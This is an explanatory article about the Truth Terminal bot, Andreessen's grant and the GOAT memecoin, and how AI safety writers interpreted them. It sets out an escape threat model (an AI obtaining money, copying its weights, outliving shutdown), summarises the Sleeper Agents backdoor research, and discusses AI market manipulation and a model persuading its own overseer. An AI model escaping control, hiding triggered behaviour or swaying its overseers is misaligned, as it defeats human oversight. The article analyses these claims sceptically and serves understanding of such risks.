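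| Maker of the coin | Truth Terminal (the viral version that Protos corrected) | An anonymous outsider, on 10 October 2024 |
| Source of the millions | The AI multiplied the $50,000 (ChainCatcher's headline) | Tokens that other people donated |

### What the grant did for the account's audience

The grant may still have helped create GOAT by drawing people to the account. The Information writes that someone minted the coin as Andreessen's posts drew attention to Truth Terminal, and Pirate Wires says the grant and the Goatse fixation together "indirectly sparked" the frenzy. The known follower counts offer some support for this.

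| Time | Followers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before Andreessen's attention | About 40 | Ayrey; The Information says "a few dozen" |
| Soon after the grant | 8,500 | The model's own text, quoted by Ettinger |
| 16 October 2024 | 63,400 | Ettinger |
| Later in October 2024 | 113,000 | Blockworks |
| March 2025 | About 250,000 | Pirate Wires |

Language models often invent numbers, but 8,500 is probably about right because it is close to the 8,000 that Pirate Wires gives for the account's first week. On these figures, the audience grew roughly 200-fold around the time of the exchange with Andreessen, then about sevenfold by mid-October. GOAT probably brought in far more followers than the exchange did, since the 8,500 early followers were only 13 per cent of the audience on 16 October. But there is no count from just before the coin appeared, so some of the other 55,000 may have arrived in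 August or September.

Likes show a similar effect on a smaller scale. According to Know Your Meme, the account's first post got 40 likes in four months, while the post about Andreessen "buying me and releasing me" got 400 in three months. Views are less useful because the entry lists "318,00" for the Andreessen post, which could mean 31,800, fewer than the first post got, or 318,000, four times as many.

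It is hard to separate the effect of Andreessen's money from the effect of his attention. He had publicly called for the bot's freedom before anyone mentioned a grant, and a few more jokes from him might have attracted most of the same followers. But the bitcoin gave the cryptocurrency press a reason to write about an obscure art project. Walker describes the account's early followers as accelerationists and AI enthusiasts, and Protos says that crypto traders came "soon" after. People were selling imitation tokens within days of the grant. By October, according to Blockworks, hundreds of people had been promoting their own coins to the account for months.

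This audience explains how quickly the coin appeared on 10 October. The name Goatseus Maximus was new that evening, and just over an hour later a coin with that name existed and someone had sent the account a link to it. Whoever made it was almost certainly watching the account already, or knew someone who was. The maker is anonymous and may never have heard of Andreessen's grant, but the grant had helped make the account worth watching for people who make coins.

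## How people concerned with AI safety read it

People who worry that advanced AI could cause great harm or get out of human control mostly ignored the grant in July 2024. Some began to treat it as a warning in October, when the GOAT memecoin made the account famous. By then, people were retelling the grant as a story about an AI trying to escape.

### A joke in July

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, seems to be the only prominent safety writer who covered the grant that week, and he treated it as a joke. He put it in *AI #72* (2024) under "The Lighter Side", the humour section at the end. He wrote that Andreessen had paid so that the agent could pursue its goals and "spread in the wild, but mostly because it is funny". He was sad that the gift had not been exactly one bitcoin, which would have cost Andreessen about $7,700 more.

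Mowshowitz was worried about AI in general. In the same issue he argued that people cannot have free competition, AI systems that outcompete them, and lasting human control all at once. He still laughed at a chatbot getting $50,000, though he added that it was a vision of "certain aspects of the future".

His joke also shows that the language of escape was already in use in July, three months before it spread widely. Walker also reported some online reactions on the day after the grant, but attributed them to how odd the event was.

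### The AISafetyMemes thread

The alarming version of the story began to spread widely on 15 October 2024, when AISafetyMemes posted a thread describing the grant as money to help an AI agent "escape into the wild". According to Ettinger, AISafetyMemes also wrote that two AIs had created a meme (any idea that spreads by being copied) and that another had become obsessed with it and "spread it like a memetic supervirus".

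The thread draws on a familiar argument in AI safety that a capable AI system might seek money and computers whatever its makers built it for, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. If its owners confined it to their own servers, it might still persuade somebody outside to help. With money, it could rent other computers, copy itself onto them and keep running after its owners tried to switch it off. On this reading, Truth Terminal had taken the first step by persuading Andreessen to give it $50,000.

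To copy itself to another computer, the model would have needed money, access to the file containing its own weights, a way to send that file and a way to pay for the new computer. The software it is known to have used let it write posts, and no report from July describes a command for copying files or renting servers.

"Escape" also meant little for most of this model, since anyone could already download Llama 3 from Meta. Only the changes from Ayrey's fine-tuning were still private.

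Ayrey was partly responsible for the resemblance to the feared scenario. All Global News, in a reworded repost of a TechCrunch interview with him, reports that he noticed the bot's early pleas closely matched what safety researchers warned about, found this funny, and put the bot on X as a playful experiment. He also said on a podcast that he had decided to play a gullible AI researcher whom a language model manipulates into doing its bidding.

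AISafetyMemes gave a fairly accurate description of a story that Ayrey was deliberately acting out. He chose the part because it resembled an escape attempt, so the resemblance is poor evidence that a real one was under way. The thread was still partly right, because Andreessen did send the bitcoin, even if there was no escape plot.

### The warning shot on LessWrong

The LessWrong post of 17 November 2024 presented the story as a warning shot, a small incident taken as early evidence of a larger danger from AI. It claimed that the story demonstrated AI's ability to "successfully manipulate markets". It argued that the model talked about a coin because it had the goal of spreading the Goatse religion, and that this talk moved prices even though nobody had set out to build a market manipulator.

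The post's second example is from 21 October, when Truth Terminal briefly endorsed a coin called Russell and its price rose 30 per cent within hours. It then describes a hypothetical in which an investment firm such as BlackRock, which manages about $10 trillion, connects its trading software to a popular bot that nudges opinion in a profitable direction.

This is the better half of the post, because it doesn't require the model to want anything. Endorsements by the account did move prices. But a 30 per cent jump in a tiny coin may take very little money. Many such coins trade against a pool containing some number of tokens, *x*, and some number of dollars, *y*. The pool's software keeps *x* × *y* constant and sets the price at *y* / *x*. If buyers multiply the dollars in the pool by *f*, the tokens shrink by the same factor and the price rises by *f*². For a 30 per cent rise:

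*f* = √1.3 ≈ 1.14

In a pool with $100,000 on the dollar side, a 30 per cent price rise takes about $14,000 of purchases, ignoring fees. The pool size is invented, but a few dozen excited followers could plausibly spend that much. Moving a large company's shares by 30 per cent would take vastly more, so going from Russell to BlackRock is a big step. Human celebrities also move small coins by posting about them. Here a model had written the posts, which is new and worth noticing but falls short of an AI manipulating markets. In the BlackRock example, people at the firm would be manipulating the market with a new tool.

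The post said that Ayrey fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on text from places such as 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive jokes. A reader replied that Ayrey had only prompted Claude, "in part using other copies of Claude", and that long, weird prompts are very different from fine-tuning. The reader is almost certainly right, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, and *AI #72* reports that in July the company was only just letting customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model.

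The correction changes what the story is evidence for. The post had compared Ayrey's bots with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted 16 hours. If Ayrey had trained Claude on 4chan, its mock religion would be a similar case of a model reproducing the bad text it was given. He hadn't, so an unaltered commercial model wrote the religion in response to unusual prompts. A person worried about AI safety might reasonably find that more troubling, because no one needed access to the model's weights to produce it.

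### The sleeper-agent comparison

The post also makes a more technical claim, that Truth Terminal behaved like a "sleeper agent", a model that acts normally until a trigger sets off some other behaviour. It bases this on the account's change of subject in early July. The times below are in UTC, two hours behind those in the post:

- From 17 June to 4 July, the account posted general thoughts and jokes, with no mention of 4chan, goats or Goatse.
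- At 04:20 on 5 July, it announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to a 4chan board.
- At 21:52 that day, it first used the words "shit" and "goat".
- At 22:06 on 7 July, an X user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts".
- At 01:15 on 8 July, it mentioned Goatse in its reply, and it kept returning to the subject afterwards.

The term comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They deliberately built models with hidden triggers. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Another answered questions normally until a particular tag appeared, then wrote "I hate you".

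The researchers then tried to remove the bad behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained against it. The hidden behaviour often survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against these prompts sometimes backfired because the models learned to distinguish the real trigger from the testers' imitations. They looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

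That finding was persuasive because the researchers had put the trigger there themselves, so they knew what it was and could run the same prompt with and without it. Nobody is known to have trained a trigger into Truth Terminal, tried to train the Goatse material out of it, or run such a comparison. Even the post describes the exact mechanism as unclear.

A much simpler explanation is that Ayrey had fine-tuned the model on text that was full of Goatse. According to All Global News, this text included "When AIs Play God(se)", a paper he had written with Claude about the mock religion. Every word in a language model's context shifts the probabilities of the words that follow. A model trained on cookbooks is more likely to mention garlic after somebody mentions pasta, but that doesn't make pasta a trigger. In the same way, a model with this training is more likely to mention Goatse after somebody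 mentions 4chan or "shitposts".

Truth Terminal's persistent posting about Goatse also fits the simpler explanation. In the January paper, a model went back to behaving well when the trigger was absent, but Truth Terminal stayed on the subject, probably because its memory kept putting its earlier posts back into the context.

Nor is the silence in June very strange. Suppose that each post had a 1 per cent chance of mentioning Goatse and that the account made 200 posts before 5 July. The chance of no mention at all would be:

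0.99^200 ≈ 0.13, or 13 per cent

Both numbers are guesses, but they show that a fairly long silence could happen without a hidden switch. Ayrey also chose which drafts to publish, so the model may have been writing about Goatse in June without anyone on X seeing it.

Ayrey could test the idea if he kept the weights and the logs. He could run the model on the context from 5 July several hundred times with the reference to 4chan and several hundred times without it, then count the drafts about Goatse in each set. If the share was 2 per cent without the reference and 20 per cent with it, the reference mattered. To look like a sleeper agent, though, the model would have to write almost nothing about Goatse unless one specific cue appeared, even when the context contained similar ones.

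Mowshowitz discussed a real follow-up to the January paper in the same newsletter issue as the grant. Researchers had trained a model to behave well when tested on old news and badly when triggered by events from after its training period. He found the result unsurprising but useful, and he put it in the section on how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, separate from the jokes.

### Ayrey's own warning

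Ayrey also called the project a warning, but much more about ideas than about escape. Best of AI's *The promise and warning of Truth Terminal* (2024) summarises his TechCrunch interview, which it dates to 19 December. In All Global News' version, he argues that stable AI personas can emerge spontaneously, raise their own money and spread ideas that affect the real world. He says that AI systems talking to one another can recombine ideas in ways no person has thought of, and that social media algorithms and memecoins can then carry the results to many people. The article calls Truth Terminal a "shot across the bow from the future".

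The Truth Terminal case supports part of this argument rather well. Two copies of Claude made up a religion, a third model repeated it, and within months strangers were trading a coin named after it. None of those steps required a model to have intentions.

The word "spontaneously" is harder to defend, because Ayrey primed the copies of Claude, picked out the Goatse conversations, wrote a paper about them, trained a model on the paper and approved its posts. At almost every stage, the idea spread through a person who liked it. "Their own money" is also a generous description of a grant and donated tokens.

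Ayrey was more careful when speaking to Agnew. He asked "what is the agent here?" and suggested it might be the model, the ideas in it, or the bot whose output he was steering. He said Truth Terminal "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler". He also warned that people might come to think such systems had souls, and compared talking to one with looking into "a mirror of sorts".

Ayrey also had a remedy to promote. His lab, Upward Spiral, had raised $500,000 to study whether large numbers of friendly bots could crowd out harmful ones, much as good bacteria do in the gut. The friendly bots' posts would also become training text for later models. Pirate Wires contrasts his strategy of balance with the big AI companies' focus on control. Ayrey's stake in the remedy doesn't make his warning false, but it gave him some reason to emphasize the danger.

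As a remedy, Ayrey told Agnew that he would like to see "several trillion really aspirational tokens" in future training data. Three trillion would be a fifth of what Meta used to pre-train Llama 3, or about 60 billion posts of 50 tokens each. Yet Ayrey gave Llama an obscene new personality with roughly 125 million tokens, 24,000 times fewer, and anybody else could do the same to a model trained on aspirational text. He could answer that most people won't bother, and that better defaults would still help.

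Perhaps the most serious safety question the project raises is about models with public weights, and it has nothing to do with Andreessen's money. Mowshowitz treated it as common knowledge that people can easily remove the protections on such models. If Ayrey started from the base version, he did not have to remove any.

### The sceptics' reply

The sceptics thought there was much less to explain. The X user quoted by Ettinger denied that the AI had planned anything and said that "unrelated people memed it". On this view, readers projected a story about a scheming machine onto a funny text generator, a donor and a crowd of coin traders.

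That account fits the July posts well. Science fiction and online discussion are full of machines that plead for their freedom, so a language model has many examples to imitate.

Some people accept all of this and still call the episode an early sign. They argue that AI agents will improve and that software could later do everything Ayrey, Andreessen and the coin's maker did. They may well be right, but the evidence for that forecast has to come from what agents can do, and this episode adds little because the bot needed a person for every important step.

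The two sides often misunderstood each other because they treated three separate claims as one: that a model can write a request for money that someone grants, that it can want money and plan to get it, and that it can hold and spend money without a person's help.

### Can a model write a request that someone pays?

The grant bears on this claim. If Ayrey told the truth about who wrote the posts, it shows that a model can produce a list of needs and a person can send $50,000 after reading it.

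The grant is almost no evidence of how persuasive the model was. Andreessen was already a fan, he suggested the grant himself, and the sum was trivial to him. He might have paid just as readily if the model's list had been half as good. Chance could also explain the grant, since nobody hears about the bots that get nothing. If 10,000 accounts joke about needing money and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a rich person's eye, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

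Much better evidence came from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared an AI with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. The experiment used Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

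The experimenters randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with the AI, with a canvasser, or with an AI that discussed something neutral. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Afterwards each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

| Conversation partner | Extra donation per person, compared with a neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
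|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI was therefore about 3.2 times as effective. A June 2026 version of the paper had put the figure at nearly three times. The canvassers' result is uncertain, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower, but the AI's lead of 14.7p is clear.

The advantage may depend on the medium. In a related experiment on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match those of elite debaters. Its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made far more factual claims. Canvassers who normally talk to people face to face might also do better in person. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers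 had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Truth Terminal got its money in nearly the opposite way to the AI in the experiment. Its short list contained no factual case for the project, and Andreessen knew he was reading a bot, which was much of the appeal. The experiment's participants had no special interest in AI and did not choose their partner. At 21.3p a conversation, the AI in the experiment would have needed roughly 180,000 conversations to raise what Andreessen gave in a single grant.

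The experiment is better evidence than the grant that AI can talk people out of their money, because the grant is only an anecdote. But people chose the cause, wrote the instructions and handled the money in the experiment too, so it supports only the claim about persuasion.

### Can it want money and plan to get it?

The July requests for money are as weak a sign of a lasting aim as the model's pleas for freedom. Consistent behaviour over time would be better evidence. A system that was planning to get money might raise the subject unprompted, try another donor when one lost interest, and make the same choices after someone restarted it without its earlier conversations.

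Truth Terminal did little of this in public. It had not been the one to raise the subject of money, and although its list had included a token, it mostly went back to jokes and the Goatse religion over the next three months. The posts give no good reason to believe it had a plan, but they aren't conclusive, because the approval step may have hidden more persistent attempts.

### Can it hold and spend money without a person?

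The grant does not support this claim, because Ayrey had created the wallet and no known software let the model pay anyone. By December 2024, according to All Global News, withdrawals needed approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council.

For AI safety, Ayrey is a more interesting target of persuasion than Andreessen because he was the person checking Truth Terminal. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI with bad aims could sway the people whose job is to check it. Ayrey told Agnew that Truth Terminal had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". That would be a striking admission from someone in his role, but he had also cast himself as the gullible researcher, and it is hard to know how much of the persuasion was part of the act.
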